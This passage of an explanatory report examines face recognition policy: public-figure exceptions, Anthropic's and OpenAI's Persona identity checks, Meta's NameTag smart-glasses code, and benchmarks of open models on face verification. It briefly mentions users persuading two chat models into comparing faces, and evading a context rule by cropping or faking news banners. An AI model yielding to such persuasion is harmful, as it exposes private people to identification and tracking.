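That last argument is weaker than it looks, because people can appear in many captioned photos against their will. A girl whose awkward school picture became a meme may be in the training data thousands of times, as may the victim of a notorious crime, though neither chose a public role. Woolf, who favours naming public figures and was annoyed by the refusals, also expects that better models could begin to identify people who aren't public figures. Models' inability to recognise private people would then protect fewer of them with each generation.

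### Where to draw the line

An exception for public figures therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes the face. The clearest test is holding high office, which would cover presidents, ministers and judges of the highest courts. It would leave out actors and athletes, though many harmless questions are about them. Counting anyone with a Wikipedia page would include them, but also crime victims and people known for one embarrassing event. A company could keep a list of approved names, which would be predictable, but someone would have to maintain it for every country and decide what to do when a person asks to be removed.

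*Contextual Identity Laundering* proposes that Claude decide based on the picture's context rather than who is in it. Claude could help when an image clearly comes from a public event or from the media, and refuse when there is no such sign or when the user's wording suggests harassment or tracking. This works well for the actor outside the school, but less well for the audience at a public event, most of whom are private people. Claude would also refuse to name a prime minister in a plain studio portrait. Users can change the answer by cropping a photo or adding a fake news banner.

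The two kinds of test work better together. A model could name someone only if they hold or have sought a prominent public role and the picture shows them in that role, for example on a stage, in a film or at a press conference. Some cases would still be hard. The LessWrong report notes the difference between a YouTuber with 20,000 subscribers and one with a worldwide following. Both have sought an audience, but the less famous one may have no security and may still work at the local supermarket. A teacher whose angry speech at a council meeting went viral is an even harder case, because she did speak in public, but only once and to forty people.

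When it's unclear whether someone is a public figure, one mistake does much more harm than the other. If a model wrongly treats a minor celebrity as private, the user is annoyed but can usually find the name with a web search. If it wrongly treats the teacher as a public figure, an angry stranger learns her name, and nobody can undo that. This is a good reason to keep any exception narrow and to refuse when in doubt, but not much of a reason to refuse to name someone as famous as Obama.

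## Identity checks that AI companies run on their users

Claude should refuse to name people in photos, and probably also to confirm that a selfie matches a passport. But Anthropic asks some Claude users for a passport and a selfie so that another company can compare them, and OpenAI does the same with some of its users. These checks are requested by the company, whereas in the consent rule's standard case the user wants the check and asks for it. A user who refuses the company's request may lose something they rely on.

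### Anthropic's identity check

Anthropic introduced its identity check in April 2026 for access to "certain capabilities" of Claude, as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* describes. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, as of November the user needed a phone with a camera and a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence. Photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs didn't count. Anthropic could also ask for a live selfie.

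Persona, a San Francisco company, runs the check. It examines the document and tests whether the selfie comes from a live person, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*. Its software also computes a face template from the selfie and compares it with the document.

Sources conflict about which Anthropic users have to verify their identity. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson described a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and who could use the check to appeal instead of losing access. But Anthropic's support page also mentions checks for access to particular capabilities, "routine platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures. The spokesperson may have been describing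 only the most common case. Under the current wording, a user with a clean record could also be asked to verify.

The motive is also disputed. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* connects the checks to a US order that blocked foreign users from two of Anthropic's strongest models, when the company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. But The Next Web reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the policy was unrelated to the rollout of those models. The company says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law.

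Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has had a category called "Verification Data". In the copy kept by ConductAtlas, the category covers an image of the user's ID and the details printed on it, a photo or video of their face, "facial geometry templates" and the result of the check. The change applies only to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

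Persona holds the user's ID and selfie. Anthropic doesn't store copies, but its staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. As the data controller, Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data.

It is unclear how long that is. In June, an earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude* said that Persona would delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but didn't give the limits. By November, the page no longer said this. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives periods for deleted chats (30 days), flagged chats (up to two years) and the safety scores attached to them (up to seven years), but none for passports or face templates. Persona's own screens may tell users more. If they don't, people are agreeing to a face scan without knowing when it will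 be deleted. That would be a problem in Illinois, where the written notice has to include the retention period.

A user who fails the check can try again several times, with better lighting or a different document, and then contact Anthropic through a form. People who lose their account after verifying can appeal to Anthropic's Safeguards team through a separate form.

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI also uses Persona, but it separates checks of age from checks of identity.

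ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. If so, it turns on protections for teenagers, which limit violent or sexual roleplay, among other things. An adult can remove these protections by sending the identity-checking service Persona a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. When the user sends both, Persona reads the date of birth on the ID and checks that the selfie matches the ID photo. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

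Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age from their chats can also stop the predictions by verifying their age, if that option is available to them. However, they then have to give Persona an image of their face, so verification has a privacy drawback too.

The check is compulsory in Italy. OpenAI has deactivated accounts whose owners missed the deadline, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains how to recover them through a different company, Stripe. The Stripe check restores access but doesn't change whether ChatGPT treats the user as a teenager. An adult who wants the teen protections removed has to verify their age through Persona afterwards.

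The identity checks began in April 2025 with developers who build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI introduced them because a small minority of these developers misused the models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The company now asks for an ID, and sometimes a selfie, for access to certain models, features and programs. One of these programs, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives security researchers hacking-related capabilities that ordinary accounts don't have. Applicants go through a government ID check and the kind of screening that banks run on new customers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

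The seven-day limit is for age checks. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* gives no deletion period for identity checks, and it says each person can verify only one account or organisation. That rule makes quick deletion harder, because OpenAI or Persona has to keep some record of earlier checks and search it whenever a new person applies. Even if each check is one-to-one, enforcing the rule therefore requires a database, though searching it by document number might be enough, without comparing faces.

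### Keeping the chat model out of it

At both companies, the user leaves the chat and Persona compares a live capture of their face with an identity document, so the chat model never has to judge the face. The company then changes the account according to the result.

This avoids several problems with asking a model to "confirm that this is me". Such a model matches faces less well than dedicated software and may miss a synthetic selfie. A user can also persuade such a model to comply, as happened with two models in Max Woolf's test, whereas Persona's software doesn't take instructions from the user.

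Requiring a live selfie and a physical document also provides some of the protection that people usually expect from consent. The user who suspects that a dating profile belongs to a colleague could show a chat model two saved pictures. Persona's check would require the colleague's physical ID card and the colleague's face in front of the phone, so it is of little use to someone acting without the colleague's knowledge.

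A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum shows how strict the comparison is. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a company reports that it began the check from an employee's account but scanned the ID of its authorised representative. Persona correctly rejected the mismatch, but the company then couldn't restart the process even with the right person, and OpenAI doesn't override results by hand.

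So a company can verify users through a separate check without letting its chat model compare faces. This weakens the practical case for the part of the consent rule that lets a model verify a consenting user, at least for account access. But if the model refuses every face comparison, users can't use it for informal ones, such as asking whether an old school photo shows them or their brother.

A drawback of this design is that a company most users have never heard of receives images of their passport and face. Soon after OpenAI announced the identity checks, a developer complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that a partner holding biometric data might go bankrupt or get hacked. Persona has since had a security incident. The Next Web reports that people found roughly 2,500 accessible Persona files on a US government-authorised endpoint, though it isn't clear how sensitive they were. The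 chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected, partly to its backing by the investor Peter Thiel's fund, which has also invested in Anthropic.

The leaked material also raises the question of whether Persona makes only the one comparison. According to a write-up on longform.social, researchers who examined the exposed code found 269 different checks, including one that compares selfies with the faces of public figures. That check would be a one-to-many search, run while the user believes their selfie is only being compared with their own passport. The write-up is second-hand, and the code shows what the system can do but not which checks it runs for a particular customer. The researchers found no confirmed flow of data from OpenAI's checks to government reports. Still, users can't consent to a search they haven't been told about,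 and OpenAI and Anthropic could easily publish a list of the comparisons they have ordered.

### Age checks without an identity

A company that only has to keep children out doesn't need to know who its users are. Facial age estimation guesses a user's age from a selfie, without a document or reference database. It is therefore neither verification nor identification, although it does analyse a face.

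Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, and it uses the British company Yoti to check people who show signs of being younger. Those users can choose a selfie-based estimate, an ID scan or another method, according to SQ Magazine. Yoti's *Age assurance the facts* (2025) claims that the company saves no data once an estimate is done. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but a service that reports only whether a user is old enough has less reason to keep data than one that may need to defend its decision in an appeal.

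Age estimates from selfies are imprecise, so operators add a margin. Yoti's *Age verification vs age assurance* (2025) gives the example of a shop that sells goods to over-18s and sets the threshold at 25. A 40-year-old passes with a selfie, but a 20-year-old, who is allowed to buy the goods, has to prove their age some other way, perhaps with the ID that the selfie was meant to make unnecessary. The selfie is the more private option, but it therefore works worst for young adults, who are most likely to need a check.

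Some methods don't scan the face. Certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information on, and Anthropic uses it to enforce its minimum age. Anthropic can't correct mistakes in this information, so its *Minimum age requirement access restriction* refers people back to the app store. Yoti also offers a reusable digital ID. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind Apple users, a user with low vision who found the face scan difficult describes using this ID to get into Claude instead. They needed a second device to display the code, and the only one they had was a school laptop.

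OpenAI may receive a user's full date of birth as well as the pass or fail result. It can use the date to move a teenager to the adult version of ChatGPT on their 18th birthday, but for someone who is already an adult, confirmation of that would be enough.

### Refusing the check

Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collects verification data "if you choose to do so". In a post quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the technology lawyer Tanya Chib objected that the policy doesn't specify what happens to people who decline, and that consent under the GDPR is valid only if people can refuse without detriment. How serious her objection is depends on what users lose by refusing, which varies a lot between checks.

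| Check | What refusing costs | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager | Teen protections stay on | An ID, for those who can't take a selfie |
| OpenAI, compulsory age check in Italy | Access to the account | A check through Stripe, after deactivation |
| OpenAI, identity check for new models or features | The new models or features | None announced |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | The extra hacking capabilities | Access through an organisation |
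| Anthropic, identity check on a flagged account | Probably the account | None announced |

The first case comes closest to free consent, because a user who refuses the check keeps a working chatbot, though an adult novelist who writes violent scenes may not consider it a working one. Developers who refuse an identity check also keep what they already have, but a business may feel it has no real choice if its competitors can use the newest model.

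In Italy the law requires the check whether or not the user wants it, so the user's consent matters little. More useful questions are whether the law is proportionate and whether a method that reveals less about the user would satisfy it.

Anthropic's flagged accounts are the hardest case. In the company's favour, it could have banned these users outright, so the check gives them a chance they wouldn't otherwise have. Identity checks also make bans harder to evade, because someone banned for using Claude for fraud could otherwise return with a new email address. The selfie makes it harder to use a borrowed passport.

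That argument depends on the flag being justified. A user whom Anthropic flagged by mistake has to submit a passport and an image of their face to keep their account. They can move to another chatbot, but OpenAI uses the same vendor, and moving is difficult for someone who has built their work around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It would be hard to call their consent "freely given" in the GDPR's sense.

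Besides consent, Anthropic's policy lists legitimate interests, legal obligations and vital interests as legal bases for preventing fraud and abuse. PPC Land calls the last of these unusual for an identity check. But legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, so if the consent is invalid, Anthropic needs a different exception for the face template. It could avoid the problem by offering a review without a face scan, such as a video call in which an employee looks at the ID.

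Having users tick a consent box makes their consent explicit but doesn't make it any freer. *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, ax Inc.'s 2025 walk-through of OpenAI's developer check, shows users ticking "I consent to the processing of biometric information" before they can start.

Users may also give up their data without gaining access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer describes passing Persona's check on 8 August 2025 and still being denied access by OpenAI, which gave no reason. OpenAI now warns that verification is only one condition for access and that it won't give details about individual decisions.

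In October 2026 Russian passport holders complained that Anthropic had suspended them right after they verified their identity. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), citing the news site Meduza, describes a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar suspensions. Nobody has shown that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Russian citizens. If Anthropic mostly checks accounts it already suspects, some bans will follow the checks regardless of nationality. One user shared a message in which Anthropic said the reason was "signals" of policy violations on the account.

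But the passport could plausibly matter. In June, Anthropic listed opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after verification, and an automated system might treat a Russian passport as a sign of that. Anthropic tells users that it uses verification data only to confirm who they are, but further down the same page it says that it also uses the data to meet "legal and safety obligations". Someone who agreed to prove their identity with a passport may not have realised that the company could also act on the nationality printed in it.

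## Meta's face recognition for smart glasses

When Anthropic or OpenAI requires an identity check, the software scans the face of the user holding the phone, whereas the camera on smart glasses points at other people. Meta sells glasses with cameras, microphones and an AI assistant under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, and by 2026 it had built much of a system for recognising the people a wearer looks at. Meta never switched the system on for customers, but its design exposes a problem for the consent rule, because even glasses that name only people who have agreed must scan everyone in view.

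### NameTag

The plans became public in February 2026, when the New York Times reported on an internal Meta document from May 2025. According to *Meta reportedly wants to add face recognition to smart glasses* (Roth, 2026), the document proposed a launch "during a dynamic political environment", when likely critics would be busy with other concerns. *Meta vs. privacy*, by the security company Kaspersky, describes two versions that Meta reportedly considered. One would recognise only the wearer's existing contacts on Meta's services, and the other could identify anyone with a public profile on a platform such as Instagram. Meta replied that its competitors offered this kind of product and it did not.

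On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of the system, which Meta called NameTag internally, was already in the glasses' companion app, Meta AI. The app was on more than 50 million phones, and some of the code had been in the app since January. NameTag would have turned each face the glasses captured into a face template, compared it with templates stored on the phone, and shown a "Person recognized" alert if it found a match. It would also have cropped and indexed unrecognised faces and kept them on the phone for later processing.

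The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined the app without running it and confirmed that the code was there. EFF described an experiment by another researcher, who connected a phone to a computer in debug mode and added a face to the app's database by hand. The glasses then detected that face whenever it came into view. EFF therefore called the code "active", while WIRED called it dormant. Both descriptions are fair, since the recognition worked but ordinary users had no way to turn it on.

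Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, said the company couldn't explain how a feature that "does not exist" would work. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". The next day, 5 June, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition software, the alert or the folder for unrecognised faces. A few fragments remained, including an inactive link for opening a recognised person's profile. Stone then described the feature as purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

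A company can build a prototype without having decided to sell it, so "exploratory" may well be accurate. "Does not exist" is harder to defend for software that a researcher got to work. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) welcomed the removal in *VICTORY*, EFF's statement, but didn't expect it to be permanent. They want privacy laws that let ordinary people sue, as the Illinois law does.

Later in June, WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reported that Meta had also licensed software for a test version of the app from Rank One, a company that sells face recognition to police forces and the US military. The licence supports up to 10 million templates, but that doesn't mean Meta planned a database that large.

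*Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reports that in August the US patent office published a Meta filing for glasses that recognise who is in view and cut clips of them into a highlight reel, for example of a dinner party. Companies patent many things they never sell. At its Connect event in September, Meta responded to privacy concerns with new glasses that have no camera, according to Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026). NameTag was still not a product that month, according to Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition*.

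### Scanning everyone to find those who agreed

Imagine a version of NameTag that follows the consent rule and names only people who have enrolled. It would work like this:

1. The camera captures the scene.
2. Software finds each face and crops it out.
3. A face recogniser turns each crop into a template. In NameTag, a template had 2,048 numbers.
4. The phone compares each template with those of the enrolled people.
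5. If one is similar enough, the wearer gets a name.

Consent makes no difference until step 4. The phone computes a template of each face before it checks whether the person is enrolled, so until then it treats a man waiting for a bus the same as a friend who signed up. Facebook's photo tagging followed the same order, which is how it came to scan Clayton Zellmer.

Training the glasses' AI assistant to refuse to name people would not have stopped NameTag from identifying a man at a bus stop. NameTag's recogniser was separate from the assistant, and his name would have appeared as an alert without the wearer asking anything.

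**Deleting non-matches at once** would make the biggest difference to him. With no stored template, nobody can search for his face later or extract it from the phone, whether by theft or under a court order. NameTag's code instead kept the faces of the people it couldn't recognise. WIRED asked how long the app would keep them, and Meta didn't answer.

One plausible reason for keeping the faces is that a wearer who meets someone at a party might want to add a name the next morning, which is impossible if the glasses have discarded the face. But people don't agree to be recognised just by meeting the wearer. If the wearer had to ask first, the app could store the template once the new acquaintance had looked at the glasses and said yes. Asking would be a little awkward at a party, but the glasses wouldn't need to keep anyone else's face.

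Immediate deletion doesn't undo the scan, however. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a company "collects" a face signature that it deletes almost immediately, and the GDPR applies even to brief processing. The man also has to trust that the deletion happens, because he can't inspect a stranger's phone.

Keeping the matching on the phone protects bystanders from Meta more than from the wearer. If the face templates never leave the device, Meta can't combine sightings from millions of wearers into a record of where somebody has been. Meta might also escape liability in Illinois, as Samsung did over templates stored on customers' phones. But if the wearer is a violent former partner, the woman hiding from him is in the same danger whether his phone or a data centre finds the match.

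If a wearer can add faces to the database, as in the debug-mode experiment, he can add someone from an old holiday photo without asking. A finished product could lock the database and accept a template only from the enrolled person's own account. That would make enrolment truly opt-in, but it would give Meta more control over the templates and so weaken its legal defence.

It is also unclear where NameTag's profiles would have come from. A class action filed in Illinois on 4 September 2026 alleges that Meta used Facebook and Instagram photos to train and test NameTag, and that the system could compare faces with biometric data Meta had taken from such photos. The source for these allegations is a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026). They could be compatible with WIRED's finding that matching took place on the phone, if Meta computed the profiles on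 its servers and sent them to the app. Meta wouldn't tell WIRED whether it had created the database, or whether data about unrecognised people would ever go back to its servers.

**Naming only contacts who opted in** comes closest to the consent rule. The narrower version that Meta reportedly considered would not have met that rule, because accepting a friend request in 2014 is not agreeing to be recognised in the street. People would also have to opt in for particular wearers, since someone may be happy for her sister's glasses to recognise her but not a former colleague's.

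Even then, strangers would sometimes get the wrong name. Suppose a wearer has 300 enrolled friends and the recogniser has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Each stranger then has about a 0.3% chance of triggering a false alert. A letter from three US senators, described in the Office of Senator Merkley's *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, estimates that a wearer passes hundreds or even thousands of people a day. With 1,000 strangers, the expected number of false alerts is

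1,000 × 300 × 0.00001 = 3 per day.

With 10 million templates, the limit of the Rank One licence, each stranger would produce about 100 false matches at the same threshold. Meta would have to set a much stricter one, and the glasses would then miss more of the people they were meant to recognise. A small opt-in list is therefore more accurate as well as more private. (The calculation counts one comparison per stranger and enrolled friend. Glasses that scan the same passer-by several times would give more false alerts, though not in proportion, since pictures taken a second apart are very similar.)

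Meta could also reduce how many people the glasses scan. The glasses could look for faces only when the wearer taps the frame, and then process only the nearest one, which is usually the person the wearer is talking to. This would be less useful to a blind wearer who wants to know who has just walked in, but the glasses would never compute a template for most people on the street. Meta could instead avoid scanning faces altogether. A friend's phone could broadcast a signal that only chosen wearers' glasses can read, and the glasses would announce that the friend is nearby. They couldn't tell the wearer which person at the table is the friend, though.

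Scanning a stranger seems to do little harm when the wearer has to tap to start, the data is deleted immediately, and the glasses match faces only against a locked list of friends who opted in. Phone cameras already detect faces to focus, and few people mind. The bigger worry is that these limits are settings Meta could change. If it loaded a different database, the same camera and recogniser could identify everyone with a public profile, and people on the street would not be able to tell. EFF's description of Meta's customers as a "distributed surveillance machine" overstates what the code of June 2026 did, but reasonably describes what a few changes could make possible.

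### Account recovery and scam advertisements

Meta previously used face recognition in Facebook's photo tagging, and it paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over this under the Illinois law. On 2 November 2021, Meta announced that it would close Facebook's face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules, while EFF argues that Meta stopped only because of the legal and financial consequences. The closure also made Facebook less useful to blind people, because its automatic photo descriptions could no longer include the names of people it recognised.

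Meta returned to face matching in October 2024, when it announced tests of two narrower uses. In the first, a user who has lost access to an account can ask Meta to verify their identity by comparing a video selfie with the account's profile pictures. Meta says it deletes the facial data immediately after the comparison, whether or not the faces match. Profile pictures are a weaker reference than a passport because a hacker may have replaced them, and the method doesn't work for someone whose profile pictures don't show their face.

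The second use is detecting "celeb-bait", scam ads that use a famous person's face to sell something such as a fake investment. When Meta's systems flag an ad as possible celeb-bait, they compare the faces in it with the public figure's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta concludes that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad. Meta says that here, too, it immediately deletes the facial data from the ad.

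Meta planned to enrol about 50,000 public figures in the scam protection from December 2024, notify them and let them opt out. It initially left out the EU, the UK, South Korea, Texas and Illinois, most of which have strict rules on biometric data. In March 2025 Meta began extending both uses of face recognition to the EU and the UK, where public figures had to opt in to the scam protection.

| | Account recovery | Scam ad detection | NameTag code |
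|---|---|---|---|
| Whose face is scanned | The user's | Anyone's in a suspicious ad | Anyone's in view |
| Reference | The account's profile pictures | Public figures' profile pictures | Templates on the wearer's phone |
| Permission | The user chooses the video selfie | Opt-in in the EU and UK, opt-out elsewhere at launch | Meta would not say |
| Faces that don't match | Meta deletes the data | Meta deletes the data | The app would have kept them |

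Scam detection shares NameTag's basic problem of having to scan people who never enrolled. Meta can't know whether a suspicious ad contains an enrolled actor until it has scanned the faces in it, and some of those faces belong to models or private people. But scam detection scans far fewer people, in pictures that somebody has already paid to publish. A false match also does less harm, because nobody receives a stranger's name and Meta still has to decide that the ad is a scam before blocking it.

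The consent rule would work badly here, because an actor who never responds to Meta's notification is a third party, and the rule would forbid a comparison meant to protect her from fraud. Opt-out seems reasonable in this case, since the comparison benefits the person being matched and the result stays within Meta's ad review. With glasses, the result goes to a wearer whose interests may conflict with those of the person identified, which is a strong reason to require opt-in.

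### Wearers and bystanders

The glasses would be most useful to people who can't reliably recognise faces. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, may walk past a close friend in an unfamiliar coat. Someone with early dementia may know that the woman at the door is family but not remember which daughter she is. Blind people have an even stronger case for using them (see the section on OpenAI's rules), which the senators acknowledged in their letter. Many other people forget names, and a discreet reminder at a work party would spare them some embarrassment.

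Nearly all of these benefits come from recognising people the wearer already knows. A daughter can enrol on her mother's glasses, as can the regulars at a blind man's local pub. The work party is a harder case because colleagues in another department may not want to enrol, but forgetting a name is a minor problem and the wearer can ask again. These benefits therefore support the opt-in version quite well, but they give almost no support to a version that identifies anyone with a public profile.

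The first difficulty for bystanders is that they don't know what is happening. In their letter of 17 March 2026, the senators point out that smart glasses often look like ordinary ones (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Meta's glasses have a small light that comes on when the camera records, but Android Authority (2026) mentions a report on people who physically disable it to film covertly. Even a working light shows only that the camera is on, not whether the wearer is filming a holiday video or running a face search. Few people would understand a second light in another colour without being told what it meant.

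A lawsuit over the existing glasses shows how little a bystander's agreement may cover. Buyers sued Meta in March, and on 31 August their lawyers expanded the case to include people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that, according to the plaintiffs, even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed hasn't agreed to let workers overseas view the footage for AI development. Swedish newspapers had reported that contractors in Kenya saw people undressing and using bathrooms. Meta disputes the lawsuit's allegations and says it filters the data to protect people's privacy. The case concerns recording rather than face recognition, but the same reasoning applies, since a bystander who agrees to be filmed hasn't agreed to have their face template stored.

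Refusing is even harder. A person who dislikes a shop's cameras can sometimes go to another shop, but nobody can avoid every pair of glasses on a train. Asking a stranger to take them off may start an argument, and the stranger may need the lenses to see. Next Reality reports EFF's view that the design makes it impossible for Meta to get consent from bystanders. This is correct for the scan, but Meta could still ask people to enrol before it stores or names their faces, and treat everyone else as having refused.

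An opt-out list would be a poor substitute for opt-in. The glasses would have to recognise a woman to know that she had opted out, so Meta would need to keep her face template and either send it to wearers' phones or check every face against it on a server. People who wanted to avoid face recognition would have to give Meta their faces, and those who had never heard of the list would remain identifiable. With opt-in, bystanders don't have to do anything to stay unidentified. Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had planned opt-in or opt-out.

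Bystanders may also struggle to get a remedy afterwards. The Illinois law covers people who never used the product, as the Ninth Circuit accepted, and so does the GDPR in the EU. But a bystander has to know about a scan to sue over it, and glasses that work as designed would give no sign of one. A regulator can investigate without waiting for a bystander to come forward. The Texas attorney general was already examining the glasses for possible privacy violations when Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026) appeared on 1 June, three days before WIRED's report on NameTag.

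## Tests of how accurately and consistently models handle faces

The software in Meta's app used a dedicated face recogniser to find matches. Under the consent rule, a general-purpose model would compare the faces itself, so it matters how often the model is right and whether it treats the same request the same way each time. Researchers have tested both, mostly on models that anyone can download.

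### Accuracy with pairs of photos

In an October 2025 benchmark, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, asked 27 open models to answer yes or no to whether two face photos showed the same person. The photos came from six standard test sets. Half the pairs in each set showed the same person, so guessing scores about 50%. Nine models averaged within one percentage point of 50%. One scored exactly 50% on all six sets, probably because it gave the same answer every time.

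The model with the best average, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, did well on easy pairs and badly on photos taken years apart.

| Test set | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos from the web | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| One frontal photo, one profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Thirty years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Average of all six sets | 81.1% | 97.3% |

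The rows on age are the most relevant to identity checks, because a passport photo can be almost ten years old. They also apply to the user who asks whether an old school photo shows them or their brother. A model's answer to that question would be very unreliable, because the age gap is large and the two siblings probably look alike.

Larger models weren't reliably better. A newer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged 70%, while its 7-billion version averaged 77%. Extra training on faces helped only slightly. FaceLLM-8B, a version of another open model tuned for faces, averaged 74%, two points more than the original.

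### Equal error rates

If a model answers only yes or no, the operator of an identity check has no threshold to adjust. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, therefore asked nine open models for a score from 0 to 100 and tested different thresholds. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. If it is 10%, one impostor in ten passes and one genuine user in ten fails. Random guessing gives 50%. A bank would not choose that threshold, but the equal error rate makes it easy to compare systems.

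The researchers dropped one of the nine models because it gave only two different scores. They tested the other eight on two photo collections, IJB-C and RFW. The last two columns of the table use RFW's own group labels.

| Model | IJB-C | RFW | RFW, "Asian" | RFW, "African" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 29.5% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 34.4% | 24.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 35.0% | 26.3% | 40.9% |
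| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 35.1% | 29.0% | 42.0% |
| Valley2 | 16.2% | 39.7% | 30.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.9% | 43.1% | 38.1% | 49.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 30.9% | 49.2% | 45.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 53.3% |

Results were much better on IJB-C than on RFW, which the researchers attribute to the number of pictures. For each comparison, the model scored every pairing of the two people's images, and the researchers averaged the scores. IJB-C had an average of about 20 photos or video frames per person, while RFW had fewer than four. A user who uploads one selfie and one passport scan provides a single pair, so RFW is the better guide to the results that user would get. Scoring many pairs is also slow. About 10,000 IJB-C comparisons took roughly 20 days on a high-end chip for each model.

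The models accept even fewer genuine pairs at stricter thresholds. The Idiap team's strictest test allowed a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate NIST's guidelines allow. At that level, the best model on IJB-C accepted 26% of genuine pairs, and the best on RFW accepted 1.4%. Going by the RFW result, a bank would expect to turn away nearly 99 of every 100 real customers.

### Differences between groups

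All eight models had their highest error rate on the RFW faces labelled "African". On IJB-C, five of the eight did worst on white faces. The way the researchers asked may matter too. The 2025 benchmark used a yes-or-no question, and every model whose results Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel broke down by group was most accurate on RFW's white faces. The 2026 study used scores and more pictures per person, and seven of the eight models did best on RFW's Asian faces. A company can't assume that a fairness result from one photo collection and one wording will hold for its own product. Differences between men and women were smaller, at under four percentage points for every model.

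The group figures in the table also understate the problem, because each comes from the threshold that suits that group, while a real service would normally set one threshold for everybody. Öztürk and colleagues tested a single threshold on RFW with FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate model in their study. The false match rate was 4.76 times as high in the group with the highest rate as in the group with the lowest, a gap of 47.8 percentage points, which implies rates of about 61% and 13%. At the higher rate, the model would mistake two different people for the same person more than half the time.

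A small gap between groups doesn't necessarily mean a model is accurate. Ovis1.5 had the smallest gap on RFW, but only because its accuracy was close to chance for every group.

### Commercial models

These figures are for fairly small open models, most of which were at least a generation old by late 2026. Fewer results are available for commercial models. The 2025 benchmark couldn't include them because of the licences on its photo collections, and the 2026 study didn't include any.

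*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports an average face verification accuracy of 90.0% for a Gemini model and 75.8% for Google's open model Gemma, so results from open models probably understate what commercial models can do. Gemini's accuracy was 94.5% for both white men and Black women but 80.1% for Asian women, which means it would be wrong about one time in five for an Asian woman, compared with one in eighteen for a white man.

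*Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could match people by their forehead creases alone. Their equal error rates ranged from about 18% to 32%. The task was unusual and the main sample had only 50 genuine pairs, so the results are weak evidence about how the models handle whole faces. They do suggest that Claude doesn't decline every comparison of people's bodies, since it answered often enough for the researchers to calculate an error rate.

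These results support OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of dedicated software for account access. They also matter when a user tries to identify someone by comparing their face with many others. Suppose a user compares an unknown face with twenty portraits from a staff page, and the model wrongly matches one in ten pairs of strangers. Even if the right person is on the page, about two of the other nineteen portraits will probably match too. A user who stops at the first match could easily accuse the wrong person.

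### Linking images of the same person

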